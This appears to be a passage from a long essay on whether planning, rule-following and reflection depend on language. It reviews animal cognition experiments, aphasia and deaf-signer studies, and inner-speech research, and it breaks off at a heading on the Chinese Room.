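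Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, chose tasks for which ravens have no known instinct. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. In the tool task, four ravens had five trials to learn that a certain stone opened a box of food, and then learned that other objects did not. The next day they saw the box with food in it but had no stone. An hour later, in another place, each raven could take one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The experimenters brought the box back 15 minutes later. On average, the ravens chose and used the stone in 11 of 14 trials. By then, one raven had invented a way to open the box without the stone.

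The bartering task was similar. Four ravens first had 35 trials of exchanging a token for food. Later, a person who had never bartered with them offered them trays with a token and three distractors, and they picked the token 143 times out of 144. They eventually exchanged about 78 per cent of these tokens. When Kabadayi and Osvath lengthened the delay to 17 hours, the ravens chose and used the stone in 89 per cent of trials and the token in 96 per cent.

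Kabadayi and Osvath emphasized first trials, in which a bird could not yet have learned that choosing from a tray leads to a reward later. Across the two tasks, the ravens chose the right object in all eight first trials and later used it in six.

They then added a piece of food to the tray, so a raven had to give up that food to take the stone or token, which would get it better food 15 minutes later. The ravens chose the stone or token in about 74 per cent of trials. When the tray held no stone or token, they always took the food.

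### How learned value could produce the same choices

In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), the ethologist Johan Lind simulated the ape and raven experiments using a program that learns from reward and does not represent the future. The program stores a value for each stimulus, such as a stone, and a value for each response to a stimulus, such as picking up the stone. After each step it adjusts the stored values in the light of what happened next:

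change in value = α × (u + w − current value)

Here *u* is the worth of any food that has just arrived, *w* is the stored value of what the learner now perceives, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. Because of *w*, an object that has led to food can itself work as a reward, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement.

An example with invented figures shows how this could produce the ravens' choices. Suppose the food in the box is worth 10, *α* is one half, and food follows directly whenever the learner uses the stone. The first success raises the stone's value from 0 to 5, the second raises it to 7.5, and after five successes it is about 9.7. The useless objects stay at 0. The next day, the tray holds the stone and three useless objects. The learner already tends to pick up the stone, so it usually chooses correctly in its first trial, even though nobody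 has ever rewarded it for choosing from a tray.

The delay is not a problem for the learner, because the stone itself has a value of 9.7, so taking it is rewarding immediately, long before any food arrives. Nothing has to happen during the next 15 minutes or 17 hours. When the box returns, seeing it together with the stone prompts the response that the learner acquired in training.

The same arithmetic explains the apparent self-control. If the tray also holds a piece of food worth 4, the learner usually takes the stone, and if there is no stone, it takes the food. Lind's program chooses with some randomness, so, like the ravens, it sometimes takes the food even when the stone is there.

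Kabadayi and Osvath had tried to show that the ravens did not choose the stone or token simply because they found it valuable. In their last experiment, the birds walked past the box or the bartering experimenter on the way to the tray, and the reward was closer in space and time. The ravens now chose the stone or token every time. Kabadayi and Osvath argued that if the item's value were fixed, the ravens should have chosen it equally often in both experiments. But walking past the box may have strengthened a learned tendency to take the stone, and learning models commonly give more weight to rewards that come sooner. The ravens were sensitive to something about the delay, but they need not have pictured what would happen after it.

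The model explains the ape control a little less well. With the figures above, a tool's value halves each time it leads to nothing, so after five fruitless trips it would be only 0.3. That would explain why apes give up carrying a useless tool, but not why some never carried it, unless they had less training with it to begin with.

Lind concluded only that associative learning could fully explain these two studies, which seems right. A simulation shows how an animal could have made its choices, without showing that it did so. People often act from learned value too, as when many of us pick up our keys on the way out without picturing the locked door in the evening.

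The jays had no chance to learn the value of storing food in a particular compartment, so their behaviour is harder to explain by past reward than the ravens' is, but easier to explain by instinct. Neither study rules out every explanation other than planning, but someone who denies that any of these animals plans has to give a separate explanation for each.

A better test would give an animal several tools that had all earned it food, and see whether it chose the one that the coming task required. Markus Boeckle and colleagues ran a similar test on New Caledonian crows in 2020. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They took the right tool for the apparatus they had seen, ignoring tools that had been useful before and a less attractive piece of food. A learner that stored only one value per tool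 could not choose this way. A learner could still do so by storing a separate value for each pairing of tool and apparatus, but it would begin to resemble one that represents what is coming, at least if it also coped with new pairings.

Some animals without words probably plan in a limited way, for tasks or places they already know. This makes the constitutive and developmental versions doubtful for planning. It remains unclear whether an animal could plan for a situation unlike any it has met, as the provident man could if told about a famine.

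### Declining a memory test

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested whether two monkeys could tell a good memory from a bad one. A monkey saw a picture on a screen and, after a delay, had to find it among four pictures. In most trials, it could first decide whether to take the test. If it took the test, it got a peanut for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. If it declined, it always got a less attractive pellet. In the remaining trials, it had to take the test.

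The monkeys remembered less after longer delays. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, they also declined more tests after these delays, and they remained accurate on the tests they chose to take. They were more accurate on chosen tests than on compulsory tests after the same delay. If they had simply learned to decline after a long wait, they would have declined good and bad memories alike, and accuracy on the two kinds of test would have been the same. The difficulty of the four pictures cannot explain the choice either, because the monkey had to decide before seeing them. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that in later experiments monkeys also tended to decline when the experimenter had given them no picture to remember.

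So the monkey's choice depended on something about its memory. Hampton (2019) thinks that some of this self-monitoring rests on introspection of private mental states. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explain such behaviour by estimates of risk. On their view, a monkey with a weak memory only weakly expects to get the peanut, and it prefers the certain pellet for the same reason it would prefer a branch with a few figs to one that might have none. It has to represent its chances but not its memory. Beran (2019) describes another objection, by Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, who found that a simple behavioural model could account for the data from the main tests then in use.

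Hampton's design shows monitoring, in the sense that the state of the monkey's memory controls whether it takes the test. It cannot distinguish introspection from estimated risk, because both lead the monkey to decline the same tests. It also does not show reflective awareness, which would require the monkey to be aware of the forgetting as its own. The test reveals little about experience, because a monkey that could not monitor its memory at all might still experience pictures vividly. Griffin, however, in *Animals know more than we used to think*, welcomed Hampton's paper as a contribution to research on mental experience.

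As well as declining a choice, great apes can seek the information they need to make it. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews experiments by Call and others in which apes chose between tubes, one of which held food. They chose at once if they had watched someone hide the food, but otherwise they bent down and looked into the tubes first. They looked more often when the food was especially good or when more time had passed since they had seen it hidden. They did not look if they had heard the food rattle inside one tube or had already found the other one empty.

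Carruthers and Williams attribute this kind of searching to a curiosity-like drive directed at the world, which doesn't require the ape to be aware of its own ignorance. On their account, the ape is trying to find out where the food is, much as a person looking for scissors opens one drawer after another without thinking about the limits of her knowledge.

### When the evidence turns out to be bad

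An animal may look for missing information without ever considering what it already believes. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, by Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues, illustrates this distinction with someone who plans to go to the beach because she believes it is sunny, but looks out of the window again when the dog comes in soaking wet. In their experiment, which Tomasello describes, apes saw the best food in one place and chose that place. When new information suggested that the best food might be somewhere else, many of the apes went back to look at the first place before making their final choice.

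This is close to the evidence a critic of Bermúdez would want, since the apes rechecked something their choice depended on. It is not quite enough, because an ape that was merely unsure where the food was might also look in the most promising place.

Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, went further by varying the strength of the evidence. They tested groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda (group sizes from 404 Media, *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*). In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue about which of two boxes held food, chose a box, got a clue in favour of the other box, and could then choose again. Seeing the food through a window was a strong clue, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. Chimpanzees usually switched boxes when the stronger clue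 came second, and usually kept their original choice when it came first.

They could have done this by following whichever clue impressed them more at the time. The next two experiments made that less likely. Live Science's *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence* describes one with three boxes, in which the experimenter removed the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzees could choose. They then preferred the box with the weak clue to the one with none, so they had not ignored the weaker evidence. In the other, hearing the same rattle twice persuaded them less than hearing a rattle and then a piece of food dropping into the box. (One complication is that a second piece of food also makes a box more attractive.)

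The last experiment undercut a clue without giving any new reason to favour the other box. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract with further details of this design, reports that 22 chimpanzees took part. Some chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple on it or a clear screen. Others chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone or a leaf. Only the stone could explain the rattle, so a chimpanzee that saw the leaf still had reason to think there was food inside. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after the picture or the stone than after the clear screen or the leaf.

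O'Madagain, who did the earlier work on rechecking but was not involved in this study, told Live Science that this experiment was the key one because the apes had to keep track of the original information. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence "within a reflective process". Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts the chimpanzees with an amoeba, which responds appropriately to chemical signals without reflecting on them. Co-author Jan Engelmann told the magazine that it is very hard to explain the chimpanzees' behaviour without some notion of reflection.

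The chimpanzees may need less reflection than he supposes. A chimpanzee that hears a rattle may think that something hard is in the box, and expect it to be food. When the stone appears, the chimpanzee learns what made the noise. It could think only about the box, the noise and the stone, and not about whether its own earlier belief rested on bad evidence. Likewise, a chimpanzee shown the picture could simply discover that the apple it saw was flat. This explanation still credits chimpanzees with a good deal of reasoning about causes, and it is hard to see how an animal moved only by habit could do as well.

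The chimpanzees therefore do more than the monkeys who declined tests. They keep track of which observation supports which conclusion, and drop the conclusion when that observation is discredited. This is strong evidence that an animal without language can do more than react to the latest stimulus, but weaker evidence of reflective awareness, because the experiments do not show that a chimpanzee regards the conclusion as its own. Christopher Krupenye, a psychologist who was not involved in the experiments, accepts that the chimpanzees reflect, but told Scientific American that he is agnostic about the content of that reflection and that they may think mainly in pictures.

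The 2026 abstract also reports an experiment that bears on Davidson's view that a creature could get the idea of error only by comparing its reactions with another's in language. A chimpanzee chose a location, with or without evidence, and a competitor then made the opposite choice. The first chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even when it could not see the evidence itself. It changed its choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the first chimpanzee did. The statistical support was fairly weak (p = .043), so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds up, chimpanzees can treat disagreement as a reason to reconsider without using language.

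### Pointing to the smaller pile

In the experiments described so far, animals worked without symbols. Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, gave chimpanzees the same problem with and without them. Two chimpanzees sat within reach of two dishes, each with one to six sweets. When one chimpanzee pointed to a dish, her partner got the sweets in it and she got the sweets in the other. If the dishes held one and four sweets, for example, she had to point to the single sweet to get four.

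Neither chimpanzee could do this consistently. Both tended to point to the larger amount, and so kept getting the smaller one. Boysen and Berntson then replaced the sweets with Arabic numerals, which the chimpanzees had already learned. The chimpanzee who was choosing now pointed to the smaller numeral straight away and got the larger reward.

Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found the same contrast in five chimpanzees who had been learning to count. This time the chimpanzees worked without a partner, and they did badly with sweets in front of them but well with numerals.

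The chimpanzees succeeded as soon as numerals replaced the sweets, so they had presumably learned how the game worked while they were failing at it. If they had not understood that they would get whatever they did not choose, they would probably have had to work it out from the beginning. Boysen and Berntson concluded that the sight of food triggered a tendency to go for the larger amount, which interfered with the choice. A "4" means four sweets to these chimpanzees, but it does not look or smell like them. The slip by the kettle that says "no coffee after four" may help for a similar reason, since it does not smell of coffee.

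This is what the instrumental version of the claim predicts. The chimpanzees could already tell which amount was larger and had apparently grasped the rule of the game, and the numerals let them act on that knowledge. On the constitutive version, they should not have had that knowledge without the numerals.

Later work makes it even less likely that symbols are necessary. Vlamings and colleagues (2006) had chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans choose between two amounts of food. Some individuals of every species learned to choose the smaller amount without numerals. The apes also did better when the experimenters covered the food, which distances the animal from the temptation without using a symbol. Vlamings and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Silberberg and Fujita in which Japanese macaques chose between one raisin and four. The macaques chose four at first, but they learned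 to choose one when choosing four earned them nothing.

A cover is less useful than a numeral in other ways, because it does not show how much food is underneath, so the animal has to remember the amount. Still, the numerals may have helped Boysen's chimpanzees partly for reasons unrelated to their being symbols.

The chimpanzees' use of numerals also falls short of being reflexive, because experimenters chose and placed the numerals, and a chimpanzee only had to understand them and point. If a chimpanzee faced with two dishes of sweets put a numeral beside each and then pointed to the smaller number, she would be using symbols to control herself. Without such behavior, the experiments support the instrumental version for symbols that others provide and make it plausible for symbols that an agent gives itself.

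### Tomasello's stages of agency

Tomasello put such findings into a general theory in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). The book's distributor, Penguin Random House, summarises the theory as four stages of agency leading to humans. Ancient vertebrates pursued goals, ancient mammals acted intentionally, ancient great apes acted rationally, and humans hold themselves to social norms. Tomasello uses living animals to represent the ancestors. According to emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, lizards represent the first stage, squirrels the second and great apes the third, while a tiny worm represents creatures with no agency.

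The stages differ in how an animal controls what it does. A lizard pursues a goal and monitors its progress. In his article on great apes, Tomasello writes that mammals also have an executive level of control, which supervises perception and action and can hold back an impulse that does not suit the situation. Great apes have a further level that supervises their decisions and lets them, for example, notice that they lack information and seek it. None of these levels requires language.

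Mead thought that people need symbols to hold back from acting and compare possibilities, but Tomasello attributes a version of this ability to squirrels. If Tomasello is right, Mead was wrong about where this ability begins. Tomasello's theory rests partly on reasoning about how an animal would have to be organised to behave flexibly, so it goes beyond the experimental findings and is less secure than they are.

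*Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* accepts Tomasello's idea of levels but sees no reason to begin them with reptiles, because many fish and some invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. It also criticises him for leaving out that any psychological agent has to be a living organism. This second objection affects his theory less, since he set out to explain how animals make decisions and could grant that only living things make them.

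The experiments raise more problems for the stage that Tomasello reserves for great apes. Hampton (2019) writes that monkeys, too, seek information when they are ignorant. Tomasello can reply that monkeys often need many hundreds of trials to learn to decline a test, while apes look into tubes with little or no training, but that suggests a difference of degree. And if Carruthers and Williams are right about estimated risk and curiosity, much of the evidence for a second level disappears for apes as well, and the case for it would depend mostly on the results on undercut evidence. Ravens also did at least as well as apes with tools and tokens, although their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago. This does not refute Tomasello, who describes only the path that led to humans, but it shows that his third stage may not be specific to great apes.

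His last stage is the closest to Mead. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* similarly contrasts great apes, which regulate themselves in pursuit of their own goals, with humans, who can also form a joint goal and regulate one another. When two people share a goal, one who wanders off partway through the task lets the other down. Someone who comes to judge her own conduct as her partner would has something like Mead's attitude of the other, and she could acquire it by working with people as well as by talking to them.

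Rule-following belongs to this stage, but the experiments on planning and monitoring do not test for it. A raven that loses its token also loses the food it could have exchanged it for, so treating the loss as a mistake would not show that it follows a rule. To show that an animal follows a rule, an experimenter would need evidence that it treats some of its own acts as mistakes even when it loses nothing by them.

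## People without language or with little inner speech, from the 1990s

If planning, following rules and reflecting on one's own thoughts depend on language, people who lose their language should lose these abilities, and people who never had a language should never develop them. Researchers have looked for these effects in stroke patients, in deaf people who grew up without a language, and in healthy adults whose inner speech they disrupted.

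Like the man Carruthers describes, adults with aphasia can provide evidence against only the constitutive version of the claim, not the developmental one. Studies of deaf adults who first encountered a language late can test the developmental version, but these adults usually missed school and most conversation too, so it is hard to tell which lack caused a poor test result. Disrupting inner speech in healthy adults can show whether it helps with a task in progress, but not whether they could have learned the task without language.

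### Reasoning and arithmetic without grammar

People with agrammatic aphasia lose the ability to use sentences but keep many single words. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man with a severe form could still work out the causes of events shown in pictures and understand that other people can hold false beliefs. After seeing that a familiar container held something unexpected, he judged that a newcomer would expect the usual contents.

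Some psychologists had argued that children come to understand beliefs by mastering sentences that put one claim inside another, such as "Mary thinks the shop is open". Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact 1st and 2nd order false belief reasoning in a patient*, tested PH, a patient whose aphasia extended to such sentences. PH still did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tasks, and did well on a wordless task about what one person thinks another believes. Grammar does not guarantee an understanding of beliefs either. Siegal and colleagues (2001), in *Mind over grammar*, cite studies of deaf children whose knowledge of grammar was not enough to explain their reasoning.

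Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, gave arithmetic problems to three men with severe aphasia. The men could not reliably match "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" to the right pictures. They got 49, 32 and 38 right out of 100 spoken sentences of this type, when guessing would give about 50. Order also matters in subtraction, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. The men got 40, 35 and 37 right out of 40 subtraction problems that tested this.

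The men could also solve problems with brackets, which resemble one clause embedded in another. Someone who works through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The men each solved between 43 and 52 of 64 such problems, and only 7 of their 52 errors came from working left to right. They were probably not reciting number words to themselves. One of them, a former professor, could write the correct number word for only 14 per cent of the quantities he saw, but he wrote the correct digits every time.

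Adults can therefore do arithmetic without sentences. But these men were using symbols, since they read numerals and were free to write down intermediate steps. A man who writes "6" and then works with it in the next step is using a symbol reflexively, even though it isn't a word. The experiment is a problem for the view that calculation is talking to oneself, but not for views like Mead's, which count many things besides words as symbols.

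Varley and colleagues limit their conclusion to the mature mind and allow that number words and grammar may help children learn arithmetic. Their patients may also be unusual. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* reviews evidence that a high proportion of people with aphasia may have substantial difficulties with numbers, and *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports a strong relationship between exact number skills and language after brain damage. Even if such difficulties are common, three men who calculate well show that calculation is possible without grammar. The difficulties may mean that language normally helps with calculation, or only that a stroke large enough to destroy language often damages other abilities too.

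### Sorting cards after a stroke

The same uncertainty affects the best-known evidence on the other side. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of the figures on them. The examiner says only whether each match is correct. Once the person has found the rule, such as matching by colour, the examiner changes it without warning, and the person has to notice the change and find the new rule.

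In 2005, Juliana Baldo and her colleagues tested 41 stroke patients and found that those with worse language, especially worse comprehension, did worse at sorting. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, repeated the comparison in 81 patients with damage to the left side of the brain. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six categories, while those without completed 4.4. Seven patients had types of aphasia that severely impair comprehension. None completed more than one category, but nearly all completed one, so they probably understood the task.

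The patients with aphasia also had much more brain damage, averaging 126 cubic centimetres against 35. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found a difference. But adjusting for the size of the damage cannot fully account for its location, and areas important for language lie close to areas important for reasoning.

This doubt remains after a comparison of two picture tests in 60 patients. Patients with aphasia scored 26 percentage points lower than other patients at arranging pictures into a story, which requires reasoning, and 19.5 points lower at spotting what was missing from a drawing, which requires less reasoning. Only the difference on picture stories was significant after statistical adjustment, but the two gaps are similar enough that they are weak evidence for a special problem with reasoning.

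Baldo and colleagues have a good answer to Varley's cases. Agrammatic patients can no longer use sentences, but they still understand most single words and may still have inner speech. Baldo's agrammatic patients often did well at card sorting. In her view, the fair test is a patient who can neither understand words nor produce meaningful speech. If no such patient can solve these problems, words may matter more than grammar. However, one patient with Wernicke's aphasia, which leaves speech fluent but often meaningless and comprehension poor, scored 70 per cent on the picture stories, above the average of 61 per cent for patients without aphasia.

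PH reasoned well about beliefs but did very badly at card sorting. This suggests that the tests measure different abilities, so it is hard to defend any general claim that reasoning does or does not survive aphasia. Baldo and colleagues say only that language supports complex reasoning, not that reasoning is impossible without it.

### What the language areas do during reasoning

Brain imaging avoids some of the problems of studying damaged brains. Researchers scan a healthy person reading sentences and then reading lists of nonsense words. Certain areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond much more to the sentences. The researchers then check whether those areas also respond when the person does arithmetic or solves a puzzle.

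*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews such experiments. The language areas respond to speech, writing and sign, and to word meanings as well as grammar. But they respond little when people do mathematics or formal logic, hold information in working memory, read computer code, or think about what others believe, and other brain networks respond instead. These results and the evidence from aphasia make a strong case that adults do not normally carry out these tasks by forming sentences.

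It is less clear that they do so without any inner speech. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish the language network from a nearby area that plans the movements of speaking. Someone who remembers a sequence by silently repeating "red, blue, red" might depend partly on that area, so low activity in the language network does not rule out inner speech. This evidence does not rule out the use of other symbols either. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that people can think about nine objects with the numeral "9" instead of the word.

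They also argue against the developmental version, because the language network is already separate from networks for reasoning in young children. But the youngest children in the evidence they cite are about four, and have been listening to people for years. They acknowledge that it is unknown how the network changes between six months and three years, when children begin to link words to meanings.

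Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language is also not sufficient for reasoning. They describe people with some genetic conditions, such as Williams syndrome, who have an intellectual disability but near-typical language, and people with brain damage who speak normally but struggle to solve problems. These people can presumably talk to themselves, but doing so may not help them if they cannot work out what to do.

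The linguist Jeffrey Watumull (2024) rejects the whole framework in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*. He argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them, primarily so that people can communicate with themselves. This is close to Vygotsky's view that a thought is completed in words. Watumull's claim could be true of some thoughts, such as a promise or a legal argument, even if people do arithmetic in another way. To test it, researchers would need to identify which thoughts language creates and then find a task that requires them.

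Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, instead takes the abilities that remain in people who have lost almost all their language as evidence for the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an inner code distinct from any spoken language. If Fodor was right, reasoning would still use symbols, but not reflexively, because people do not address this code to themselves or know how to read it.

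More recent imaging of causal reasoning agrees with Fedorenko and colleagues. In *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness*, participants read pairs of sentences, and in some pairs the first sentence described a cause of what happened in the second. The language areas responded less to these pairs than to unconnected ones, so the researchers think it unlikely that the language system draws the causal inference. Findings from patients are less uniform on reasoning about other people. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* (Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues, 2025) reports problems with such reasoning in people who are gradually losing speech to a brain disease. These diseases can affect much more than language, so the results cannot show what losing language alone would do.

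### Deaf adults who met language late

Many deaf children have hearing parents who do not sign, and some grow up with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues stress that this harms their thinking in many ways, but that they can still learn mathematics, follow chains of cause and effect, and gain rich knowledge of the world.

Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf and had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She then learned many words but hardly any grammar; one of her sentences was "The frogs are the boy holding." On a test in which she chose the missing piece of a pattern, she solved every problem that only required matching what she could see, but 20 per cent of those that required working out how several parts were related. She was also consistently poor at arranging pictures into stories, although she did at least as well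 as average on jigsaw puzzles and block patterns.

Chelsea's brain scans were normal, so damage to neighbouring areas cannot explain her results, but her lack of schooling might. Baldo and colleagues reply that her parents had only six and nine years of school and scored normally. But six years is much more than none, especially for tests that resemble school exercises. Chelsea also had a considerable vocabulary by the time of the later tests, yet her reasoning scores remained low.

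Evidence from Nicaragua concerns a narrower ability, understanding that someone can hold a false belief. From the late 1970s, new schools in Managua brought together deaf children who had previously had little contact with one another. The pupils developed a shared sign language, which younger children then made richer. In a study published in 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave adolescents and adults who used this language a false-belief test based on picture stories, with very little language. In one story, which appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Social Mind*, a woman's drink is replaced by a vase of flowers while she is reading, and she drinks from the vase because she thinks it is her glass.

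The adults who had learned an early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and failed the test. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years. Those whose language developed during that time also got better at understanding false beliefs.

These adults had lived among other people for decades, so ordinary social experience had apparently not been enough. This is some of the best evidence for the developmental version, though the sample was small, and people who learn new signs probably also have more conversations about what others think. The finding that infants seemed to expect a woman to act on a false belief is hard to reconcile with the developmental version, unless infants have a simpler ability than the one that the picture stories test.

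The Nicaraguan adults could already sign to others, and presumably to themselves, but they lacked a way to talk about beliefs. Their results therefore suggest that particular words or conversations help people think about minds. They do not show that a person without any symbols would be unable to plan or follow a rule.

### Memories of life without words

A few people have described what it was like to have no language. Helen Keller, whose testimony Mead cited, lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and began to learn words at six. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she wrote that before her teacher came, "I did not know that I am."

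Keller had described the same period differently in *The Story of My Life* (1903). When she wanted bread, she imitated cutting and buttering it, and when she wanted ice cream, she pretended to work the freezer and shivered. She once locked her mother in the pantry. Soon after her teacher arrived, Keller locked the teacher in a room too and hid the key under a wardrobe. Hiding the key to keep the door locked seems to have involved planning, even if she could not yet think of herself in the way she later could. She also had some symbols, since she and her family understood her gestures.

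Keller wrote both books as a well-read adult who knew what people expected her to say about language. She admitted in the first that she could not always tell her own thoughts from those she had read. Melville Ballard, a deaf teacher, gave the opposite testimony, which William James published in 1890. Ballard remembered that as a boy, before he had learned any written language, he wondered how the world began. Wittgenstein asked whether Ballard could be sure he had translated his wordless thoughts into words correctly, and the same question applies to Keller.

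People who lose language as adults can describe being without it without relying on memories of early childhood. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor, whom Baldo and colleagues quote, described a "dramatic silence" in her head after a stroke, and said she could still think in pictures. The art critic Tom Lubbock, who lost much of his language to a brain tumour, wrote that his experience of the world was "essentially unchanged", as quoted in Nautilus' *Language Is the Scaffold of the Mind*. Their reports are evidence that experience does not depend on having words available, though both had spent most of their lives with language and needed some of it to write.

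### Keeping inner speech busy

Experimenters can also disrupt inner speech in people who have not had a stroke. In 2003, Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake published experiments in which people worked through lists of arithmetic problems. On some lists they only added or only subtracted, and on others they alternated between the two. The extra time it takes to switch between tasks is called the switch cost. In some conditions people also kept repeating something aloud, which makes it hard to say "add" or "subtract" to oneself. In a comparison condition they tapped a foot.

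The calculation is simple, as invented figures show:

| Condition | Average time for unmixed lists | Time for an alternating list | Switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second task | 42 seconds | 50 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Foot tapping | 44 seconds | 52 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Repeating aloud | 46 seconds | 62 seconds | 16 seconds |

In this example, both extra tasks slow people down overall, but only repeating aloud makes switching harder. Emerson and Miyake found that repeating aloud greatly increased the extra time people needed to switch, while foot-tapping did not. The effect also depended on how clearly the page indicated which operation came next. They concluded that people use inner speech to remind themselves what to do. This is a reflexive use of symbols in the full sense, and the foot-tapping condition is the kind of control that Reed's counting-backwards experiment lacked. People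 could still switch without the reminder, but more slowly.

In *Verbal interference paradigms* (2022), Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed 101 studies of this sort. They concluded that inner speech probably helps people remember and categorise easily named things, remind themselves what they are doing, and do mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps with reasoning about others' beliefs or about detailed visual material.

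Carruthers proposed that sentences combine information from separate mental systems. In an experiment he relied on, adults had to find a hidden object by combining the shape of a room with the colour of a wall. They did badly while repeating speech they were hearing, but not while tapping a rhythm. According to Baldo and colleagues, later experimenters concluded that language was helpful for this task but not crucial. Another group gave a similar task to five people with aphasia and also found that language was not essential. Experiments on belief show a similar pattern. In one, repeating speech made people worse at a wordless task about beliefs, but they still did better than chance.

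Baldo and colleagues mention a comparison in which inner speech helped European American participants with certain non-verbal problems but could hinder East Asian American participants. An experiment on one population may therefore overestimate how much people in general depend on words.

### People who report little inner speech

People also differ in how often they notice themselves talking silently. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) proposed the name "anendophasia" for having no experience of inner speech. They compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech did worse at remembering words and judging whether words rhymed. The two groups performed alike at switching between tasks and telling similar figures apart.

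The result for task switching is surprising, because disrupting inner speech makes switching harder for most people. In a report from the University of Copenhagen (2024), Nedergaard suggested that people who do not talk to themselves have learned other strategies. Some said they tapped with the index finger for one task and the middle finger for another. If they used the taps to remember which task they were doing, they had made up symbols for their own use. This would support the view that people can guide themselves with symbols other than words, but it would also make the experiment a poor test of whether they need symbols at all.

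It is uncertain whether anyone in the group had no inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences in memory and rhyming as an original contribution but finds no compelling evidence that some people lack inner speech entirely. People may have it without noticing, or may understand the questions differently. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies inner experience by having people carry a device that beeps at random and describe what was in their minds just before the beep. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), he argues that anendophasia is a matter of experience, and that describing an experience faithfully is different from validating a psychological construct. On this view, differences in memory scores cannot show what a person experiences. They do show that the questionnaires detect a real difference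 between people, since the two groups differed most clearly on tasks that depend on the sound of words.

### Planning, rules and reflection

The constitutive version looks wrong for planning if the symbols are sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia who can still do planning tasks. The developmental version is also doubtful. Before Chelsea had any language, she did household chores and looked after younger siblings, which is hard to do without thinking ahead. But she pointed, gestured and mimed, as did Keller. Anyone who counts mime as a symbol would need evidence that Chelsea used it to guide herself as well as to ask for things.

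Rule use is harder to assess, because card sorting does not distinguish following a rule from conforming to one. A patient who keeps matching by colour may grasp the rule or may repeat what the examiner last called correct, and one who fails may have trouble finding a new rule but still be able to hold himself to one he knows. Arithmetic is better evidence, because Varley's three men could multiply by 13, 15 and 18. They had not learned these tables by heart, so they were applying a procedure to new cases. It would be useful to know whether they also objected when someone else broke the rules, for example by ignoring brackets, since that would show they treated the rules as standards without being able to put them into sentences. But they had learned the rules at school from people who explained them, so their cases do not settle the developmental version.

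Of these capacities, reflective awareness most plausibly requires language, but its tests are the least direct. The Nicaraguan signers had trouble understanding other people's false beliefs until they had better ways to talk about beliefs. They may also have had trouble thinking of their own beliefs as mistaken, since both require some idea of what a belief is, but the picture stories tested only their understanding of other people's beliefs. PH's results suggest that people who have this idea can still use it after losing the grammar that might have helped them acquire it.

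Reflection in adults also does not seem to need a constant inner voice. To answer the questionnaire, people who report little inner speech had to notice how their own thoughts usually come to them, and they could do this even though they reported that those thoughts seldom come in words. Aphasia is a less telling case. In one study that Baldo and colleagues describe, 82 per cent of people with aphasia reported hearing the word they wanted in their heads while being unable to say it, so they were aware of what they were thinking with the help of inner speech.

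## Whether machines understand the symbols they use, from 1980

People with severe aphasia can often think things they cannot say. A machine might do the reverse and use words aptly without understanding them. Machines now do well at Descartes's test of conversation, but using symbols reflexively also requires understanding them. It is hard to tell whether a machine does, and philosophers were arguing about how to tell long before any machine could hold a conversation.

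### The man in the Chinese Room

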